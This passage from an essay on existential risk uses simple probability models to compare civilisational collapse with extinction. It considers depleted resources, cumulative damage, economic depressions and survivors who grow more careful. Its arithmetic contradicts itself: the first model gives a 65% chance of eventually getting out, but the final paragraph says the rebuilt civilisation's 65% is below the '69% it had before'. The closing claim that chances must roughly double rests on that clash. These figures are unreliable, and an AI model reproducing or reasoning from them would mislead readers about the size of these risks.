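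Suppose that a civilisation in a time of perils has a 30% chance of getting out safely, a 10% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of collapse, and that a collapsed civilisation has a 90% chance of rebuilding to the same stage. If *P* is its chance of eventually getting out, then

$$P = 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times P$$

which gives *P* ≈ 65%. Immediately after a collapse, the chance is 90% of that, or about 59%. A collapse is then about a tenth as bad as extinction.

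The result changes if each attempt is harder than the last. A civilisation uses the most accessible coal, oil and phosphorus first, leaving its successors with what is harder to extract. If the chance of getting out halves after every collapse, from 30% to 15% and so on, and collapse becomes correspondingly more likely, *P* starts at about 43% and falls to 21% after the first collapse. A collapse is then about half as bad as extinction, and the survivors' prospects fall just short of what Parfit's claim requires.

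How fast the chances fall also affects what we should do. If they fall quickly, we have reason to leave fuel and phosphorus in the ground for later attempts, and a nuclear war that used them up would be worse than a pandemic that left them alone. If they fall slowly and humanity might need hundreds of attempts, slight but lasting damage, such as poisoned soil, could add up to a serious loss. Ordinary setbacks would matter a little too. If the time of perils carries a 0.2% risk of collapse each year, a depression that prolongs it by ten years adds about a 2% chance of collapse. If a collapse reduces our prospects by a fifth, the depression reduces them by 0.4%.

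Survivors might also learn from a catastrophe and, having rebuilt among the ruins of cities, be far more careful with dangerous technology. The catastrophe really would then have made their civilisation wiser. With the first set of numbers, if every rebuilt civilisation had a 40% chance of getting out safely instead of 30%, and so collapsed less often, its prospects just after the collapse would be about 65%, still below the 69% it had before. The chance of getting out would have to rise to about 63%, more than double the original, for a collapse to leave humanity no worse off.
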